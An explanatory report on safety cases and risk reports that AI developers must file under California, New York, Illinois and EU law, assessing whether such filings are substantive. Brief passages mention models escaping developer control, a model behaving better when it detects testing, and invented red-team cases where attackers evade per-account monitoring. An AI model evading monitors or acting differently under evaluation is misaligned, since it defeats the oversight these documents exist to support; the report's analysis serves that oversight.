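# Safety cases and risk reports that AI developers must file by law: substance or formality

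## What these documents are and what would make one substantive

Several laws now require developers of the most capable AI systems to document how dangerous those systems are and why the danger is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a safety and security report on each model to the AI Office, which regulates such models. Other industries have had similar duties for decades. Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and impact assessment in the United States dates back to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. The concern with all such duties is that a company can file everything the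 law requires without informing its readers.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer has to state that the risk of someone using its new model for cyber-attacks is acceptable. It could write this:

> We take the risk of cyber misuse extremely seriously. Our experts tested the model extensively before release, following industry best practice, and we have robust safeguards in place. We consider the remaining risk acceptable and will keep it under review.

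Or it could write this:

> The model completed 9 of 40 simulated attacks on a company network with safeguards off and 2 with them on. In those 2, the tester used the programming interface to split the work across several accounts, and we monitor only one account at a time. We had set the limit at zero before testing. We consider the remaining risk acceptable for the chat product, but we are holding back the programming interface until our monitoring can link accounts. We did not test attacks on industrial equipment. The regulator has the scripts and the logs.

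Both passages reach the same verdict on the chat product. But the shorter one is boilerplate, meaning that it would be equally true of any other AI company. Nobody could show it to be wrong. A reader could dispute the longer passage by asking whether 40 attempts are enough, or why it leaves out industrial equipment, where an attack might do the most damage.

### Three kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four components: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it does, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. Under the objective in their worked sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing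 an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Forty simulated attacks are far too little evidence to show that. Even if the invented model had failed at all 40, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and breaking into a test network is very different from causing a thousand deaths. The argument has to connect the two in steps that a reader can inspect: what a serious attacker needs, how much of it the model supplies, who can get access, and what the monitoring catches. This is why Buhl and colleagues insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices amounts to a safety case. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

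Safety engineers want more than this. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term but dropped half the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly come at the end of development, and their argument is roughly that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the case.

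A risk report is looser than a safety case because it need not argue for any single claim of safety. The developer states the risks of its systems, the measures it has taken and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after those measures. For the invented model, cyber-attack would be one entry alongside others such as biological weapons and loss of control, each with its own measures and residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into stages that roughly show what a full report would cover. The developer sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, compares the estimate with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. The list of risks is the weak point, because it contains only those the developer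 thought of and chose to include. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

An impact assessment predicts the effects of a planned action before anyone decides whether to take it. For the invented model, the developer would write it before release, perhaps before training, and would ask who is likely to be attacked, which of them have poor defences, and what the developer could change while changes are still easy to make. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives the method two aims: to make the people who build a system think about its effects early, and to leave a record of what they decided and why, so that others can hold them to account and make better policy later. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) argues that the form is promising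 because it joins a description of harms to a way of identifying who must remedy them. Timing matters more here than for the other two documents, because the same text filed a month after launch would describe something already done.

AI companies have also been writing a fourth kind of document, the safety framework, which is easily mistaken for a safety case. A framework is a company's plan for all its advanced models, setting out which capabilities it will test for and which results would trigger more safeguards. A safety case concerns one system. It can rely on the framework, but the framework may be inadequate even if the company follows it perfectly. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case that relies on the framework also has to justify it, by explaining why a model that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough.

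### What compulsion adds

Companies published such documents before any law required them to. A compelled document is one that a law requires a company to publish, send to a regulator or keep ready for inspection. The legal duty changes several things.

A law sets a minimum standard. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before an international summit in 2025, and four had done so. The deadline had not yet passed, but a voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it, and only for as long as they choose to keep it. A law also applies to reluctant companies, and it penalizes them for failing to file and often for making false statements. It can also let a regulator demand missing data or send a document back, whereas a journalist who finds a gap in a voluntary report can only write about it.

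The argument for requiring these documents by law is strongest where only the firm has the relevant knowledge. Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful where a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people able to estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. He thinks this is true of algorithmic systems. But the same imbalance makes the regulator depend on the firm's expertise, which gives the firm a good deal of discretion over what it investigates and how it words the results.

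A legal duty to file also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A prosecutor or plaintiff might later quote any frank sentence in court, such as "our monitoring looks at one account at a time". Leaving the point out is also risky if the law punishes omissions, but a vague sentence usually carries very little risk. The incentive is stronger where the paperwork itself brings legal protection. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec describes how American law, in fields from environmental protection to securities, reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures. She finds little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct. A company that can gain this protection has good reason to invest in the structure and the file that describes it, but less reason to find out whether either works.

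### Four tests of substance

In this report, a document is substantive to the degree that it is specific to the system, relies on evidence that could have turned out differently, lets an outsider check it, and can change a decision. A developer that files the required document without meeting these criteria has complied only formally.

A substantive document is *specific* to the company and model it covers. If the text would still be true with a rival's names substituted, it describes the industry. The European Commission found this fault in the risk assessment of the online marketplace Temu. A less obvious failure is to offer real evidence about a different system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed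 in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

A document is *evidenced* when readers can identify a possible test result that would have made the developer write something different. In the invented example, the limit was zero, the model scored two, and the developer changed its product plan. "Our experts tested the model extensively" does not identify such a result. An expert panel whose members all work on the product, or a test so hard that no present model could pass it, produces some evidence, but everyone knew the outcome beforehand.

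A substantive document is *checkable*, meaning that it gives an outsider enough of the method and the raw results to repeat the work, or at least to see where it might have gone wrong. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes the names of the experts the developer consulted and the script that ran the evaluation. How much of this the public should see is debatable when the subject is weapons or hacking. A document can be closed to the public and open to a regulator, but it then meets this standard only if the regulator has people able to check it.

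A substantive document must be *able to change a decision*. Someone with authority must read it while the decision is still open, and there must be possible findings that would alter that decision. Kroll and colleagues observe that safety review in AI companies often lacks a veto. They also doubt the value of an appointed critic with neither independence nor influence, who can supply only the appearance of scrutiny. In their view, the test is whether the organisation agreed in advance to treat a certain kind of objection as decisive. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a modest device of this sort. Its argument allows for a fixed amount of later improvement in the model, beyond which the developer must write a new safety case.

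Length is not one of the tests. Analysis takes more words than boilerplate, as the invented passages show, so a two-page account of catastrophic risk deserves suspicion. But a long document is not necessarily substantive, because boilerplate is easy to produce in any quantity. A long document also takes its reviewer more time than it took its author. Length is not a fault either. Feakins and colleagues mention that safety cases sometimes grow long because engineers analyse each component as well as the whole.

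Since the tests are independent of one another, a document can do well on some and badly on the rest. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank, in which the risk department found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The finding was specific to the bank and its portfolio, and it was unfavourable, which is good evidence that the result was not fixed in advance. The analysis was very good, but the bank was not going to act on it. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run by depositors and collapsed. The reverse can also happen, as when a board cancels a launch because of a vague memo that no one can check.

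A document can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Kroll and colleagues also cite a healthcare model that picked out high-risk patients for additional care. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Careful people can make the same kind of mistake in these documents, but if the claims can be checked, someone else may catch it.

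### Learning or symbolic compliance

Whether a duty to write analysis makes anyone analyse is the open question, and there are two serious expectations about it.

One way these documents can help is by teaching the organisations that write them. An engineer who has to explain why 40 tests are enough may discover that they are not. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to have this effect, because the developer and its reviewers can stress-test an explicit argument and find gaps in the risk assessment. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly, because fear of liability and the pursuit of profit will get in the way of early, honest thinking. He is more hopeful about the long term, because the records are useful for later policy even when compliance is patchy, and keeping them for years may change the industry's culture.

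According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt, a critic within AI alignment research, believes that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They say his complaint applies to the degenerate kind, which safety engineers call "paper safety" and which merely confirms a decision already made. Their reply seems fair for proper safety cases, but it leaves open which kind a legal duty will tend to produce.

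The other expectation is symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the visible signs of obeying a law without changing their practice. The idea comes from Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organisations who studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. In her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), Edelman named three features that leave a law's meaning to the organisations it regulates: its terms are ambiguous, it governs procedures, and its enforcement is weak. Employers responded to the Act by creating new offices and posts. If such an arrangement survived legal challenge, other employers copied it, and it eventually became the standard form of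 compliance.

Her later work with two co-authors extended the account to the courts. Employers set up internal grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Some judges then came to accept a procedure's existence as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, so employers had in effect written the standard by which courts judged them. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, applies the idea to financial regulation and identifies slightly different causes: ambiguous law, the lack of clear outcome measures, and the legal intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. Most of these causes seem to apply to AI law too. "Acceptable" catastrophic risk is at least as ambiguous as "discrimination", and nobody has a good outcome measure for a catastrophe that has not happened.

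Edelman does think that law affects employers. Her earlier article, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argues that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s created an expectation of fair treatment, and that employers responded with formal protections for their staff. Early studies, which Kalev and Dobbin (2006) review in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government reviews of employers' affirmative action improved the numbers and rank of Black employees, though the evidence for the years after 1980 is sparse. These findings contradict Edelman less than they seem to, because she named weak enforcement as one of the conditions for merely formal compliance. Government reviews may turn formal compliance into substantive change.

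The two expectations predict different things. If organisations learn, successive documents should change where the system has changed, and developers should report which of their earlier predictions failed. Some results should be unflattering, and an occasional launch delay should be traceable to the analysis. If compliance is symbolic, there would be new job titles and tidy templates, and different companies' wording would become more alike. The verdict would always be "acceptable", and it would be dated close to the launch. Reviewers would gradually start to treat the presence of a section as proof of its substance.

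Some signs fit both accounts. Companies that copy a good method from each other will also start to sound alike, so similarity alone is weak evidence. Thin documents in the first year are weak evidence too, since Selbst, who is hopeful about the long run, expects a poor start. The third or fourth round of filings will be more informative, particularly if it shows whether developers ever report results that go against their own interests.

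## What each law requires, and whether it asks for a good document or only for a document

Whether a thin document breaks the law depends on which law applies. Large AI developers are now subject, or soon will be, to five sets of rules about documenting risk: the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. All five require a company to produce a written document. They differ in what else they require, and five separate duties are easy to confuse.

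### Five duties

The simplest duty is to file. A developer must produce a document with the required contents by a deadline, and publish it or give it to an official. Anyone with a checklist can verify that the developer has complied.

A duty to be truthful forbids false statements and usually misleading ones. A developer that ran a single test can truthfully write "we tested the model for cyber misuse", though a court might find this misleading.

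A duty to make the report adequate concerns the quality of its analysis. A developer breaches it by testing too little or missing an obvious hazard, even if everything in the report is true and it is filed on time. Only this duty requires a good document, and someone has to be able to judge its quality. A law can make that judgment easier by prescribing the tests, as China does for its security self-assessments.

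When a law requires a company to follow its own plan, the plan's promises become binding. If the plan promises that outside testers will examine every new model, launching one without that examination is a breach. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little.

Finally, a law can require the company to reduce the risk it finds. Without that duty, a developer could publish an excellent analysis showing that its model would greatly help attackers, and then release the model anyway. American environmental law similarly lets an agency go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly studied the harm.

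### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the paperwork falls on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute requires three documents from them (text in the legal archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

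One is the frontier AI framework, which the developer publishes on its website. It must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient. Its closest provision to an adequacy standard requires the developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment, but the developer decides what counts as adequate.

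Another is the transparency report, due before or at the launch of each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third parties took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card (the technical document that companies usually publish with a model) satisfies the duty if it contains this information. The legislature encourages disclosure that matches best practice but does not require it.

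The remaining document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must send this summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot obtain the summary, because the statute exempts it from California's public records law.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows all three. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human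 oversight. The invented model in the previous section helped people attack company networks. If a human attacker directs such a model closely, the risk seems to fall outside the definition, and a developer could omit it from everything it files in California.

California's statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It also obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and breaking the framework carries the same penalty as failing to publish it. This is the most demanding part of the law, but it requires a developer to reduce risk only as far as the developer's own framework does. The developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to accept the justification.

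The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause mentions only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementation, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute is much more explicit about the companies' role than about verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of safety incidents, but not frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal use. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and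 think the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of it resembles California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York adopted California's revenue threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a transparency report that, as in California, is due before or at deployment. Companies that only build products on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers.

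The important difference from California is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to receive reports and make rules. The office could perhaps specify what a summary of a risk assessment must contain, which nobody in California has a clear mandate to do. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General others. The Attorney General can sue large developers that fail to report as required or that make false statements (New York Law Journal, 2025).

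The penalties are modest. According to Morrison Foerster, the Attorney General can now seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the sums in the original act. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists a penalty for failing to file the separate disclosure statement, which identifies the company. That penalty is $1,000 a day, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in a minute.

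Illinois' SB 315 also follows California's pattern. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists nearly the same contents for the transparency report, and developers are again encouraged but not required to match best practice. Illinois makes one small addition that could help outsiders, requiring developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains this as a way to make claims about models easier to verify.

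The larger addition is a compulsory annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party to carry it out each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this, and that the Illinois law sets detailed rules for the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Attorney General and a state agency receive the audit report, and that the developer keeps it for the life of the model plus five years.

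The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, and the value of the audit depends on that scope. The auditor can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but it is less clear that the auditor could object to a promised test because it was a poor one.

Private citizens cannot enforce the filing requirements in either state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says both statutes expressly bar private lawsuits, but California's contains no express bar and only reserves civil penalties to the Attorney General. California's law also lets employees sue over retaliation. An employee who knows that a report lacks substance therefore has some protection there, though mainly if the problem amounts to a violation or a serious danger. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

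### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act, by contrast, regulates the work behind the document. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model using methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act therefore requires developers to do this work adequately and to reduce risk, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

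Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but Article 55 does not by itself require them to publish a report. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, calls for fuller documents. The news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance that neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

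Signatories to the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a framework covering their models, and a Model Report on each model by the time it reaches the market. They can get a short extension if they supply an interim report. The Model Report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It includes evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The Model Report is the closest to a safety case of all the documents in these laws. The public sees much less of it, because signatories have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

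The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

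The Commission began by asking more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It sent the requests in late August and was reviewing the replies in October. Arab48 notes that the requests do not mean any company has broken the law. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. An official who reads a thin report therefore has to check the model's release date before deciding what the developer had to do.

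### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own user count put ChatGPT over that threshold. The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web in reply to a prompt.

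The company has to assess the systemic risks of its service before the rules begin to apply, every year after that, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 requires the assessment to be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, considering their severity and probability. The company must also adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" that suit the particular risks it finds, in the wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. An independent auditor checks compliance every year.

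Reports disagree about when ChatGPT's first assessment is due, but January 2027 is the date to use. Under the statute, the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, so the exact day depends on when OpenAI received the notice. The Commission's announcement, as reprinted in EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also gives January 2027. PPC Land gave the end of December, which is four months from 31 August. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), published on the day of the designation, gave the end of November, which cannot be right because it is only three months from 31 August.

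OpenAI must send the completed assessment to the Commission and to Ireland's media regulator, but it does not have to publish it until three months after it receives the auditor's report. If the first audit takes the full year the rules allow, OpenAI could wait until spring 2028 to publish.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million users are those who use its search function, and many conversations involve no search. OpenAI must assess the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. Even if that case fails, they argue, the assessment should examine how the model selects and ranks sources, how this affects publishers, and how the new advertising works.

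The DSA's risks also differ from California's. They include illegal content, harm to minors, users' mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. An assessment could cover all of these well and barely mention biological weapons or loss of control. To avoid duplication, the AI Act's preamble presumes that a model embedded in a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. For the most capable models, such risks are the main reason for Article 55.

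The table compares the five laws.

| | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Frontier developers, with extra duties on large ones | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
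| When | Model Report by market launch | Transparency report by launch; internal-use summary every three months by default | Transparency report by launch, from January 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 2027; yearly audit from January 2028 | Four months after notification, then yearly and before high-impact features |
| To whom | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; a state agency and the Attorney General for audits | Commission and national regulator |
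| Main contents | Why the risk is acceptable, test results, samples, safeguards | Approach to ten topics; summaries of assessments and results | Similar to California | Similar to California, in machine-readable form | Service-specific assessment of listed risks, and mitigation |
| What is public | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Transparency report; audit report under the Act's publication rules | Assessment and audit reports, after the audit and without confidential parts |
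| Who may reject it | Commission | No agency approves it; a court decides if the Attorney General sues | Courts; the new office for some provisions | Courts; the auditor can report non-compliance | Commission; the auditor can give a negative opinion |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek | 6% of worldwide turnover |

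A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could face fines of up to $1.2 billion under the DSA, $600 million under the AI Act, and $1 million per violation in California.

### A thin but true report

Suppose that such a developer launches a model and publishes this on the same morning:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework. The results were below our thresholds. An outside firm took part in one assessment. We applied the safeguards that the framework describes.

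In California, the report touches on each of the four summaries that a large developer owes, so the developer has probably met its duty to file. Every sentence in the report is true, so the developer has made no false statement. Whether it has followed its framework depends on what it promised there. If it promised to publish test scores, the report breaches the framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

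The Attorney General would have two arguments left. The better one seems to be that the penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document", and a summary of results has to include some results, whereas "below our thresholds" gives only a conclusion. A court could reasonably reply that a short summary is still a summary. The other argument is that the report misleads by suggesting the developer did more work than it did. The Attorney General would need evidence of what the developer did, and the good-faith exception would help the defence.

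The state can look for such evidence. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a September subpoena to OpenAI, during an investigation that includes an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state sued in November. According to California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. These allegations concern honesty and conduct, so the state would find it much harder to pursue an honest developer that filed a thin report. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document, but this doesn't cover analysis that a developer never wrote down.

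SB 53 has no procedure for sending the report back or delaying the launch, even if the Attorney General won. California seems to want more than this. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state proposed legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

The same report would probably pass in New York from January 2027, unless the new office makes rules that require more detail. It would probably pass in Illinois too. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the failures penalized there, including failing to file, making false or misleading statements and failing to obtain an audit. From 2028 an auditor would check what the developer did, not just the report's four sentences. But if the developer had kept to a modest framework, the auditor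 could honestly report that it complied.

A report this thin would fall well short of the AI Act's Code because it gives no justification, no samples and no account of what would change its conclusion. But the Code is voluntary, so whether the developer broke the law depends on what it did. If it tested the model thoroughly but wrote little down for the AI Office, it may have met most of Article 55, and the Commission could demand the missing documents. If the report is short because the testing was poor, the developer has breached Article 55 even if the report is truthful. The Commission could then evaluate the model, order further safeguards and impose a fine.

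The DSA lets a regulator act most directly against a poor assessment. If OpenAI submitted four sentences like these about ChatGPT's effects on minors or elections, the Commission could treat the assessment itself as the breach, because the law requires it to be specific and proportionate. OpenAI would also have to produce its supporting documents on request. The Commission has already enforced this duty, fining Temu €200 million in May 2026 over a generic assessment. It opened that case five months after designating Temu and decided it 19 months later. By then a platform has reached its next yearly assessment, and an AI developer may well have replaced the model.

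## How to test the argument on the page

An official who thinks an assessment is inadequate has to show where its argument fails, and can do much of this with the document alone. The order of reading matters because long documents tire readers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, warns that reviewers who have to find an argument in hundreds of pages may check little more than its presentation. A good order is to find the main claim and its scope, list the smaller claims it depends on, and match each of those with evidence. The reader then checks what level of risk the developer set as acceptable and when, and looks for evidence against the main claim, before deciding whether the conclusion follows.

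Suppose a developer publishes this about a new model. The passage and its numbers are invented.

> Our safeguards keep serious cyber misuse of the model rare. Outside specialists made 300 attempts to get the model's help with a serious attack, and none succeeded. In an earlier round, 4 of 200 attempts succeeded, all by the same method, which we have since blocked. We rate the remaining risk as low.

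The developer gives real numbers and admits an unfavourable result, but the argument still has large gaps.

### The claim and its parts

The main claim is in the first sentence, and its scope is vague. The developer doesn't define "serious" or "rare", say which attackers it has in mind, or say whether the claim covers the programming interface as well as the chat product.

A narrow scope is acceptable if the developer admits it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers only novices with less than $30,000 who use an AI assistant to cause harm in one particular way. It therefore needs a separate claim that the assistant poses no risk of that kind by any other route. Without that claim, a developer's case could be sound for novices but not cover criminal gangs.

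Safety engineers often draw the smaller claims as a tree. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called claims-arguments-evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the model cannot help an attacker". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result or a log. An argument is the reason the lower claims together establish the one above.

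Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance one for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can, so that "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model failed this set of exercises". Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises are a fair test of the original claim. The notation records these assumptions as side-claims. It also has a place for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

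Here is a small tree for the invented developer's claim, with most of its branches adapted from Clymer and colleagues.

- Claim: safeguards keep serious misuse of the model rare.
  - Claim: attackers who use the product rarely get past the safeguards.
    - Claim: testers rarely got past the safeguards. Evidence: 300 attempts, no successes.
    - Side-claim: the testers asked for the things real attackers would want.
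    - Side-claim: the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers.
    - Side-claim: the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in the product.
    - Side-claim: the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
  - Claim: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working as attackers learn.
  - Side-claim: no other route to serious misuse matters, such as theft of the model.

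The developer has offered evidence for one of the eight lines below the main claim. Some of the others would be easy to support. For example, a record of the software settings would show whether the tested safeguards match the ones customers get. Others are hard to support. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show, for instance, that a model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. A reader should at least expect the developer to acknowledge the hard ones.

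### The threshold and the bad news

The developer gives a rating of "low" but doesn't say what would have made it "medium". In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone runs the tests. Aviation already has such limits. A critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. According to Levy and Perl, no major framework for regulating AI states acceptable risk in numbers. Their testing method models random faults and leaves out deliberate attacks, so it would not settle a question about misuse, but setting the limit before testing is sensible there too.

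Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit at the top of their tree of claims because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one. That is a fair position. Their template still isn't vague, because the claims further down have definite pass marks, such as the model scoring no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of exercises. A verbal limit on overall risk is tolerable if tests can show the claims beneath it to be false.

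A reader can check whether the developer set the limit in advance by looking for the same limit in an earlier dated document, usually the company's framework. If the limit first appears next to the result, the developer may have chosen it to fit that result.

The invented passage admits that 4 of 200 attempts succeeded in the earlier round. Safety engineers disagree about whether writing a safety case encourages people to look only for supporting evidence, so this admission counts in the developer's favour. But "which we have since blocked" could mean that the developer blocked the whole method or only the four prompts that worked. If the second team just repeated those prompts, its clean result shows very little. A better test would tell new testers about the old method and give them time to look for variations on it.

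### What 300 clean attempts show

Medicine has long had a version of this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug trials, recommends asking of any claim that a drug had no serious side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The second question has a mathematical answer. If *n* independent attempts each have probability *p* of success, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. This value is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. It is close to 3/*n*, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 attempts the bound is about 3/300, or 1 per cent.

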